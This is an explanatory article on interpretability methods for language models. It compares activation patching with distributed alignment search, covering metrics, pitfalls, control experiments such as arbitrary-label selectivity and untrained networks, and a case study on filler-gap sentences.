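# Activation patching and distributed alignment search: do they locate the same components in a language model?

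## How activation patching measures the effect of a component

Activation patching and distributed alignment search (DAS) are methods for finding which internal parts of a language model carry out a task. With either method, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that call for different answers, copies internal values from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Activation patching copies a complete internal vector. DAS first trains a direction or small subspace, then copies only the part of the vector that lies in it.

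Researchers use both activation patching and distributed alignment search to map which layers of a model matter for a task. The two methods sometimes produce different maps, and therefore different accounts of how the model works. Activation patching is simpler because it requires no training, so Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use it as the reference for judging learned methods.

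### The parts of a transformer

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, the embedding. Nearly all current models are transformers: stacks of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as a plain sum:

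vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

They leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block reads it, a common simplification in the field.

The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

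The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. A mask hides later positions, so information flows only from left to right. The second block, a small feed-forward network or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions.

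After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token (the readout) into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

A researcher may be able to tell from a head's output whether the sentence contains the word "who", even if the rest of the model doesn't use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, separates such descriptive findings from causal ones, which require an intervention. It defines a component's causal importance as the change in a measure of the output when someone replaces the component's activation and lets the remaining computation proceed normally. The replacement could be zeros or an average over many inputs, but in activation patching it is usually the same component's activation on a second, carefully chosen input.

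### Two runs and one copy

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, use pairs such as these:

- "The man knows that the teacher liked", which needs an object next, for example "her".
- "The man knows who the teacher liked", which can end there with a full stop, because "who" already is the object of "liked".

Linguists call the link between "who" and the empty place after "liked" a filler-gap dependency. To predict the right continuation, the model has to carry information from the fourth word to the last.

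The "that" sentence is the base input, whose run a researcher changes, and the "who" sentence is the source input, which supplies an activation.

1. Run the model on the source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base input and record the logits of "." and "her".
3. Run it on the base input again. At one site, say the output of one head at the position of "liked", discard the vector that the model has computed and insert the saved one. Let everything downstream compute as usual.
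4. Compare the logits with those from step 2.

Each comparison tests one site on one pair of sentences, so a full experiment repeats steps 3 and 4 for every head or layer of interest and averages over many pairs. The positions in the two sentences have to correspond. When the sentences differ in length, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) matches the last token of each phrase.

The method is selective because the two sentences differ very little. Both are in English, concern a man and a teacher, and stop after a past-tense verb. A component that responds only to these shared features has the same activation in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Patching any site at "The man knows" also has exactly zero effect, because these words come before the difference and the attention mask blocks information from later words. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim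 and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of source input determines what patching locates. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", activations from an Italian translation locate where the model stores the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" locate where it handles the landmark.

### Log odds and the total effect

The unit of measurement is the log odds of the source answer against the base answer. Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, so the total cancels when one probability is divided by another, and the log odds are just a difference of two logits:

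z = log [ p(".") / p("her") ] = logit(".") − logit("her")

Arora and colleagues measure the effect of an intervention by its log odds ratio. They multiply p(base answer)/p(source answer) in the base run by p(source answer)/p(base answer) in the patched run, and take the logarithm. This equals z in the patched run minus z in the base run. Zero means the intervention had no effect, a positive number means it shifted the model towards the source answer, and a negative number means it shifted the model away from the source answer.

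The natural standard of comparison for a component's effect is the change in z from switching the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this change the total effect, T, which is the value of z in the source run minus its value in the base run.

For example, suppose z is −2 in the base run, so that "her" is about seven times as probable as the full stop, and +4 in the source run, so that the full stop is about 55 times as probable as "her". Then T = 4 − (−2) = 6. If patching one head changes z from −2 to −0.5, the head's effect is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, a quarter of T. Dividing the effect by T gives the normalised logit difference used in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), where 0 is the unpatched run and 1 is the full switch.

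In this example the patched model still gives "her" the higher probability. A score based only on how often the answer flips, such as interchange intervention accuracy (the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer), would count this pair as a failure and leave out the head's contribution.

Kumon and Yanaka adjust the ratio for the part of their data that tests words such as "any", which need a licensing context such as "no". Whether a context licenses "any" has little to do with the competing word, so they compare the probability of the same word across the two inputs. On filler-gap pairs, which they run in both directions, their version of the ratio gives the same average as the original.

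### Sites where the effect must equal T

At some sites, a researcher can know the effect of patching without running an experiment. Suppose they replace the residual stream at every position after layer 5. Layer 6 takes only those vectors as input, so it and every later layer compute exactly what they computed in the source run. The output is therefore the source output, and the effect is T, which is 6 in the invented example. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for any complete layer, provided that the two inputs have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding. The same holds at the readout, because only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow it. Experimenters can use these identities to test their code. The identities also mean that the effect of activation patching can never exceed T at such a site, though the effect of a learned direction can.

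Patching a single position within a layer carries no such guarantee, because the output also depends on the other positions, which still hold base values. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in which two film reviews differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching only one of these words produces roughly half the effect of patching every position. The smaller effect does not count against the patched site, because half of the evidence is at other positions.

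Patching part of a layer can have an effect larger than T. In Pythia-410m, another small model, patching the adjective and the verb together gives 120.3% of T at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The patched run mixes base and source vectors in a way the model would never produce by itself, and it can favour the source answer more strongly than the source run does. A score above 100% would therefore prove there is a bug if a complete layer were patched, but not if only a few positions were.

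In the sentence about the teacher, the architecture fixes part of the single-position map in advance. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the embedding of the fourth word. Copying that vector is equivalent to switching the input, so the effect there is T. The effect at "liked" is zero because both sentences have "liked" in that position. After the last layer, the effect is T at "liked", where the output is now read, and zero at the fourth word, whose vector no later computation uses. Every model that can do the task will show these four values. Mechanisms differ in the depth at which the effect moves from the fourth word to "liked" and in the route it takes.

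### What the residual stream accumulates

This can mislead anyone who uses a map of the residual stream to identify which layers matter for the task, because late layers score high at the last token whether or not they contribute to it.

An invented model has six layers. Heads in layers 3 and 4 bring the information from "who" to "liked", adding 4 and 2 to the log odds, respectively. The MLP blocks and all other heads behave identically in both runs. The table shows the effect of activation patching at the last token.

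| Layer | Patching the attention output | Patching the residual stream after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

Layers 5 and 6 contribute nothing to the difference between the two answers, yet their entries in the right-hand column are as high as any. This is because the vector after layer 6 still contains what the heads in layers 3 and 4 added, so patching it copies their contributions too. The left-hand column shows which layers produce the difference.

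Kumon and Yanaka report a pattern of this kind in Pythia 1B, where a few heads in the middle layers carry the filler-gap effect to the last token and the residual stream's score there climbs steeply around layer 7. The score climbs because the effect has reached that token, so the high scores afterward are not evidence that the model works out the dependency in its last layers.

A map of the residual stream over positions and layers shows where information is at each layer. Arora and colleagues describe the stream as an information bottleneck, because a feature of the input that affects the output must be present at some token in every layer, or it would not reach the next one. To find out which component moved or changed the information, a researcher has to patch the outputs of heads, attention blocks and MLP blocks.

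Patching a head's output changes everything downstream that depends on it, so the head's score combines its direct contribution with the responses of later components. If an MLP in layer 12 amplifies what a head in layer 7 has written, the amplification counts toward both the head's score and the MLP's. In real models, the component scores therefore need not add up to T. Path patching, a finer variant, lets a patch reach only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing a head that acts only through a later component from one that acts directly while the later component boosts or dampens its signal. These two cases look identical under ordinary patching.

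### Choices that change the result

Activation patching involves no training, but researchers must still choose how to run it, and Zhang and Nanda found that different choices can lead them to identify different components.

To make the second input, some researchers swap a word for a comparable one, such as "who" for "that", while others add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They patched the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The scores peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped words. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

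Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use, and they looked for signs of this in a well-studied task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, heads known as name movers attend from the last token to the right name and copy it. On ordinary prompts, 0.58 of their attention goes to that name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles exchanged, whereas noise leaves the attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a set of earlier heads that steer the name movers then brings the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap, but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap produced the sharper peak. The evidence is still a good reason to prefer pairs of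 natural sentences.

The result also depends on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of "John", most of their variants missed two or more of the three name movers, but almost every variant found all three when they instead altered the first mention and "Mary". Patching with a pair of sentences finds only the components that handle the difference between them, so a single pair with "who" and "that" cannot show whether a component responds to the grammatical structure or to the word "who". Kumon and Yanaka vary the filler across their constructions to avoid this problem.

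The choice of metric has comparable effects. Probability is a poor measure of small contributions because the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to one logit can raise the probability by anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points, depending on where it starts. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide negative effects. GPT-2 small contains two heads that make the correct name less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the altered prompt had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. As a result, probability detected only one of the two heads, while logit difference detected both.

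Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference has a weakness too, since it rises when a patch merely damages the model. In the invented example, a patch that removed the model's preference between the two answers would bring z from −2 to 0. This would count as an effect of 2, a third of T, although the patch carried no information about "who". Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals such cases, because the logit of "her" falls while that of the full stop does not rise.

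Then there is the direction of the copy. Many experiments pair a clean prompt, on which the model does the task, with a corrupted one, on which it cannot. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two imaginary circuits:

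- Component C needs both A and B. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so only this second experiment finds them both.
- Component C needs only one of A and B. Restoring either brings the behaviour back. Corrupting A alone does nothing, because B covers for it.

Neither sentence in the pair about the teacher is corrupted, since each has its own correct continuation. Kumon and Yanaka run every pair in both directions and average the results, which balances the data but can hide a difference between the directions.

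### Blind spots

Patching one site at a time can miss effects that need several sites at once, as the first of these circuits shows. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. The highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. Patching the layers one by one would therefore have understated their joint effect, although joint patching doesn't show which of them is responsible.

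How often patching single sites misses an effect depends on the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested every second layer of six small models on 78 tasks. They patched each position alone and also together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer, and kept the version in which the position contributed more. Where adding the other region increased the position's contribution, the median gain was only 0.002 of T. On those tasks, at least, patching positions alone missed little that patching pairs within a layer would detect. They did not test combinations across layers, where Zhang and Nanda found their gaps.

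Backup components are harder to deal with because they can make a head look less important than it is. In some models, when a researcher disables a name mover, another head that had been idle compensates for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that normally contributes 1.5 to the log odds would appear to contribute 0.45. It would still be visible but might rank below heads that contribute less and have no backup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives such redundant pathways as one reason published circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and says these circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

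According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), patching a single site cannot in general show whether a head's effect holds beyond the runs that produced it. The paper proposes a direct test that adds the two interventions that single-site patching leaves out. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly write that a patching result holds for the kind of prompts in the experiment and does not by itself extend to others.

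Finally, effects can cancel, both between components and within a single activation. The heads that push against the correct name do so even when the model gets the name right, and a circuit that includes the helpful heads but omits these can seem to recover more than the full performance. Within an activation, if one part of the vector raises the log odds by 3 and another part lowers them by 3, copying the whole vector gives a score of zero, the same as for a vector that the model never uses. An activation may also hold several variables when the researcher is interested in only one. Activation patching measures the net effect of everything in the vector that differs between the two runs. To examine one part by itself, a researcher needs a way to choose that part and an intervention that copies only that part.

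## How distributed alignment search learns a subspace

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to overcome two limitations of earlier work. First, researchers had to guess which group of neurons (entries of the activation vector) might hold a variable and test the candidates one by one, and the number of candidates grows very quickly with the size of the network. Second, they had to assume that each variable has its own neurons. Researchers had argued since the 1980s that a concept may instead correspond to a pattern across many neurons, and that one neuron may take part in several patterns.

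### A hypothesis and its predictions

A researcher who uses DAS starts with a hypothesis about which variables the network computes to reach its answer. The researcher writes this hypothesis as a high-level causal model, which is a small program with inputs, intermediate variables, an output, and a rule for computing each value from earlier ones. For the sentences about the teacher, the program could have one yes/no variable, "there is a fronted object", and a rule that outputs a full stop after "liked" if the value is yes and "her" if it is no.

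The program predicts the result of copying a variable from one run into another. If that variable alone determines the answer, the prediction is always the source run's answer. If the answer depends on two variables, the prediction can differ from both runs' answers.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and there are two hidden neurons:

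h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network's answer is "true" if its output is above zero, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose we hypothesize that it stores p and q separately and then combines them. Take a base input with p = 0 and q = 1, and a source input with p = 1 and q = 1. Copying p alone from the source to the base should change the answer to "true", since q is already 1. But copying h₁ gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and copying h₂ gives −0.86. Both outputs are below zero, so the answer stays "false", which means that neither neuron alone represents p.

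The network stores p separately, along the direction a = (0.94, 0.34). The dot product of the hidden activation with a equals p for every input. Copying only this component into the base activation changes it from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), and the output becomes 0.08, which means "true".

If the source input is instead p = 1 and q = 0, neither run answers "true" by itself, and activation patching would reproduce the source answer, "false". Copying along the direction a still gives "true", because it takes p from the source and leaves q as it was in the base. Combining values from the two runs in this way is the main thing a subspace intervention can do that activation patching can't.

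Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network, after the copy, gives the same answer as the high-level model after the corresponding copy. In the example, it is 100% for a and lower for either neuron. A high score supports the hypothesis only for the kind of intervention tested. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, DAS checks whether the hypothesis reproduces the network's behaviour under a specified family of interventions, usually swaps between pairs of inputs.

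An average over inputs can also hide differences between them, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds a step after a one-dimensional DAS search. This step links two inputs if the swap works in both directions, then groups the linked inputs to find which inputs the hypothesis fits.

### The training procedure

In the tiny network, anyone can read the direction off the weights. In a language model, a researcher has to search for it. If **b** is the activation at a site in the base run and **s** the activation there in the source run, the intervention along a single direction **a** of length 1 is:

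patched activation = **b** + ((**s** − **b**)·**a**) **a**

The dot product measures how far apart the two activations are along **a**, and the formula moves **b** by that distance. The result has the source's value along **a** and the base's value in every perpendicular direction. Training works as follows:

1. Choose a site and collect pairs of inputs, each with the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap.
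2. Freeze the model's weights and start with a random **a**.
3. Run both inputs as in activation patching, but insert the patched activation from the formula instead of the whole of **s**.
4. Calculate how improbable the predicted answer still is, and adjust **a** by gradient descent to make it more probable.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the training pairs, then fix **a** and measure its effect on new pairs.

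The usual measure in step 4 is the cross-entropy loss. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, where the predicted answer is always the source answer, it is the sum over all training pairs of

−log p(source answer | **b**, **s**)

This loss keeps falling as the probability of the source answer approaches 1, even if the model is much less certain of that answer when it reads the source input. Learned directions produce larger effects than activation patching, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of the difference to this loss.

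Training can be short. Arora and colleagues generate 200 pairs per task, swap base and source to get 400, and update the direction 100 times. In Pythia-70m, a small model whose activations have 512 entries, the average log odds ratio rose from 0.02 for the random starting direction to 7.21 after 25 updates and 7.55 at the end. Unlike activation patching, however, DAS depends on training settings. With a learning rate one-fifth as large, the final score was 5.57 in Pythia-70m, and in the smaller Pythia-14m it was 1.63 instead of 3.91. A low DAS score may therefore reflect a poor search or an unimportant site.

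For a subspace with more than one dimension, DAS trains an orthogonal matrix, which expresses the activation in new coordinates without changing lengths or angles. The intervention takes the first k coordinates from the source, keeps the rest from the base, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. A hypothesis with two variables assigns a separate block of coordinates to each, and the two blocks can come from different source inputs.

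### From one direction to the whole activation

If k equals the full number of dimensions, every coordinate comes from the source, so converting back returns **s** exactly, whatever matrix training produced. This is activation patching, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

The methods therefore differ in how much of the activation they copy and in whether training selects what is copied. Training has a large effect when the subspace is small. In Arora and colleagues' benchmark, copying along a random direction in Pythia-1b gives an average log odds ratio of 0.03. Copying along a DAS direction gives 10.74, compared with 4.23 for copying the whole activation. The random and DAS directions are both one-dimensional, so the gap between them comes from training.

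In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73. In the third layer, DAS fell to about 0.50, or chance. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores only the identity of the first object, never scored above 0.55. These figures are the best of three training runs and come from the training pairs, so they show that a fitting subspace exists but don't measure how well it transfers to new pairs.

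Their second experiment shows that a subspace can score perfectly without storing the relation it appears to represent. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that controlled the relation between the two words with an accuracy of 1.00. But when they trained a second rotation inside that subspace, they could separate out the identity of one of the words with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the network that compares objects gave an accuracy of 0.51, which indicates that its subspace did store the relation.

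### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS in this form requires the researcher to choose the subspace's size, k, in advance. For an activation with 1,024 entries, a complete search would require training once for every k from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Interpretability at Scale* with Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation.

Boundless DAS gives every coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its value comes from the source. For a single variable that occupies the first coordinates, the weight of coordinate i is essentially

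sigmoid((boundary − i) / β)

where the sigmoid function turns large positive numbers into values near 1 and large negative ones into values near 0. The boundary is a trainable number, and β controls how gradual the transition is. With a boundary of 100 and β = 10, coordinate 90 has a weight of 0.73, and with β = 1 its weight is almost exactly 1. Training starts with a gradual transition, so that gradient descent can shift the boundary, and then lowers β. For the evaluation, all weights become 0 or 1. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same technique to avoid the manual search. A further extension, HyperDAS, also automates the choice of site, according to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026).

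Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. The task was to answer "yes" if a price lies within a given range and "no" otherwise, which Alpaca does correctly 85% of the time. They compared four hypotheses:

| Intermediate variables in the hypothesis | Highest interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 |
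| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 |

A random rotation scores about 0.50 on the first two hypotheses and 0.60 on the others, so the hypotheses that compare the price with a bound are clearly ahead. At one of the best sites, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the accuracy for the hypothesis with two bounds from 0.83 to 0.53. This rules out that any large enough subspace would work, but it doesn't show whether training found a variable that Alpaca uses or a convenient way to control its answer. The successful subspaces needed only 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions for each variable, but the rotation that selects them has 16.8 million trainable parameters.

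### Scores on arbitrary labels

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, tests how much of a DAS score comes from this freedom. It compares seven ways to choose a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, using the same formula for each direction. Only DAS trains on the model's output. A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell from an activation which of two kinds of sentence the model has read, and its weights serve as the direction. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation for one kind of sentence from the average for the other. The remaining methods are a clustering technique, a variance-based technique, linear discriminant analysis, and a random direction.

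Arora and colleagues take the highest log odds ratio at any position in each layer, then average over the layers. DAS has by far the highest raw score. For Pythia-1b, the score is 10.74 with DAS, 3.66 with probes and 3.17 with difference-in-means.

They then replace the correct answers with arbitrary words. In the task where "John walked because" should continue with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she", the new answers are "dog" and "give". A language model would not normally link a person's gender to these words, so a large effect shows what the training can achieve without a suitable mechanism in the model. Selectivity is the effect on the real answers minus the effect on the arbitrary ones.

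| Model | DAS, raw | Probe, raw | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Pythia-160m | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| Pythia-1b | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS keeps a lead in the smallest models but loses it from Pythia-160m upward. The drop from raw score to selectivity is particularly steep in Pythia-1b on a simple filler-gap task, where "I know what the uncle grabbed" should end with a full stop. DAS falls from 10.69 to 1.23 on this task, while the probe falls only from 3.61 to 2.51. A probe's selectivity can even exceed its raw score, because its direction may happen to push the arbitrary words the wrong way, which makes the subtracted score negative.

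DAS can succeed with "dog" and "give" because the formula uses **a** twice, once to measure the difference between the two runs and once to change the activation. Training must find a direction along which the activations for John and Jane differ and along which moving the activation makes "give" more likely than "dog". An activation with hundreds or thousands of dimensions often has such a direction. The site must still contain information about gender, or the dot product would not separate the two cases. A high score on arbitrary words is therefore evidence that the site contains this information, but not that the model uses it to choose those words.

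Selectivity is a rough correction. A site may carry the model's real mechanism and also allow DAS to create an artificial one. A high control score then lowers the selectivity without making the original finding false. In two case studies, on filler-gap sentences and on the word "any", DAS and probes largely agreed on which positions matter most in each layer, even though the DAS effects were much larger. At least in these comparisons with probes, the location of a DAS effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

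### Effects in untrained networks

A network with random weights provides another check on DAS, since it has learned no mechanism for the task. Arora and colleagues found that DAS produces effects in Pythia-1b even before training. This is possible because a random network still turns different inputs into different activations, and its output still depends on those activations, so DAS can learn a subspace that connects the input to the output.

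Geiger and colleagues had seen the same problem with their object-comparison task. In small random networks, DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy above chance, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They concluded that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result supports this for small networks, but it also shows that DAS becomes more able to do so as the network gets wider, and the activations of language models are very wide compared with a single yes/no variable.

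When Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, the architecture Alpaca is based on, accuracy ranged from 0% to 69% across positions. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. At the high-scoring positions, the learned subspace mostly pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. The score fell to 0% on a random model with a different seed, and when Wu and colleagues changed the instructions or the surrounding text.

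Running DAS on an untrained network shows how high the score can get without any learned mechanism in the network, which is essential for interpreting a trained network's score. Artificial effects could still be larger in a trained network, because its activations are far more organised and DAS may be able to exploit connections in them that a random network lacks.

### Maps without restrictions

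All of these experiments use linear maps, since DAS only rotates the activation. The definition of a high-level causal model doesn't require the map to be linear, and a network might store a variable in a curved arrangement that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

They proved that it can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

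- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with some space left over.

The proof works because an activation that is unique to its input identifies that input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables, and place them in separate coordinates. If swapping coordinates between runs creates a combination that no input produces, the map can send it to an activation from which the network gives the required answer. The score is then perfect, but because the map itself computes the variables, the score is not evidence of how the network performs the task.

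The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. On the object-comparison task, flexible non-linear maps reached an accuracy of more than 80% in a randomly initialised network. On the task of choosing the right name after a sentence like "Kristi gave it to", they were nearly perfect in randomly initialised Pythia models. Non-linear maps also hid differences between layers. In the trained object-comparison network, the accuracy of linear maps for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but the accuracy of non-linear maps was almost perfect in all three layers. A researcher could therefore use the linear maps, but not the non-linear ones, to find which layers hold these variables.

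The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, while unrestricted maps find every variable everywhere. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between, and advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly.

Some evidence supports that restriction. As Pythia-410m learned the task with the names, the accuracy of the linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map scored near 100% from the start. A single direction is even more restricted. In Pythia-70m it has 512 trainable numbers, while the matrix for a full rotation has 262,144 (512 × 512). But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task, and the effects on "dog" and "give" in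 CausalGym came from single linear directions. Keeping the map linear and the subspace small rules out the extreme case in the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses what DAS finds.

### What held-out tests can detect

Evaluating the subspace on pairs not used in training is a safeguard, but how much it proves depends on how those pairs differ from the training pairs. Arora and colleagues make sure that no test sentence appears in the training set, but both sets use the same templates and vocabulary. Their DAS directions for arbitrary words passed this test. It can detect a direction that works only on the training sentences, but not one that relies on a regularity shared by the whole template.

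The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, but failed when the training and test sets had no names in common. Wu and colleagues also tested Alpaca on inputs that differed from the training data. A subspace trained with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 worked just as well with a range of $2.51 to $5.51 (accuracy 0.95, compared with 0.94). Adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered the highest accuracy only slightly, from 0.86 in the main experiment to 0.83. The same changes reduced the random LLaMA model's score to zero, so they distinguish it from Alpaca.

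A direction that merely makes "yes" more likely could pass every other test if the answer words never changed, so Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca to answer "True" or "False" and reused the subspace they had trained on "yes" and "no". The highest accuracy was again 0.83, but the results got worse in the top few layers at the last token. The subspace in those layers appears to be partly tied to the answer words, while earlier layers seem to hold something closer to the comparison between the price and the bounds.

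A direction can transfer well to new words and new answers and still act through a route that the model does not normally use. Failure is ambiguous too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in written addition, in two versions of a model at different stages of training. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping them produced the predicted answer on only one and eight of the 64 held-out problems (1.6% and 12.5%). This is good evidence against those particular subspaces, but the model may still have a carry variable. As Wu and colleagues point out, the network may store a variable non-linearly, or the researcher may have tested the wrong hypothesis.

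## A direct comparison on filler-gap sentences

Two research groups have studied the same seven kinds of English filler-gap sentence, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", in the same family of models. One group used distributed alignment search, and the other mainly used activation patching. Both conclude that the models handle the seven kinds similarly, but their results can give readers different impressions of which layers are responsible.

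They address the same problem from linguistics. Many theories use one rule to explain why "liked" can go without an object after it both in questions and in sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked", although the two look quite different. A language model, which learns from text alone, could have found that common rule or picked up a separate routine for each kind of sentence.

### One direction for seven constructions

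Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used rank-one DAS, which learns a single direction, to look for a common rule. They built pairs of sentence openings from templates, one with a filler (the fronted word or phrase that belongs in the gap) and one without. The table shows an example of each construction and how often they found it in 16,622 sentences of English web text.

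| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Next words | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | "." / "him" | 308 (with "wonder") |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | "." / "him" | see above |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | "?" / "him" | 82 |
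| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | "was" / "him" | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | "." / "the boy" | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | "was" / "it" | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | "." / "the boy" | 6 |

If the model has one general way of registering a gap, a direction that DAS learns from some constructions should also work on the others. Boguraev and colleagues therefore trained on all but one construction and tested on the one left out. They trained a separate direction for the residual stream after every layer, at every position from the filler onwards. Their main results come from Pythia-1.4B, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models gave similar results.

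A direction could also transfer for reasons unrelated to filler-gap structure, so the study includes two control tasks. One is subject-verb agreement ("The boy that the man liked is", "The boys that the man liked are"), where the model has to carry information over a similar distance but there is no gap. The other contrasts verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "Yesterday that boy liked him" and "Last night some man ran." Its answers are the same full stop and pronoun as in the embedded questions, so a direction that only made a full stop more likely would score well on this control too.

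The directions transferred much better to the held-out constructions than to either control. The difference was statistically significant at every position in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences. This is good evidence that something in the residual stream distinguishes gap from no gap in a similar way across the constructions.

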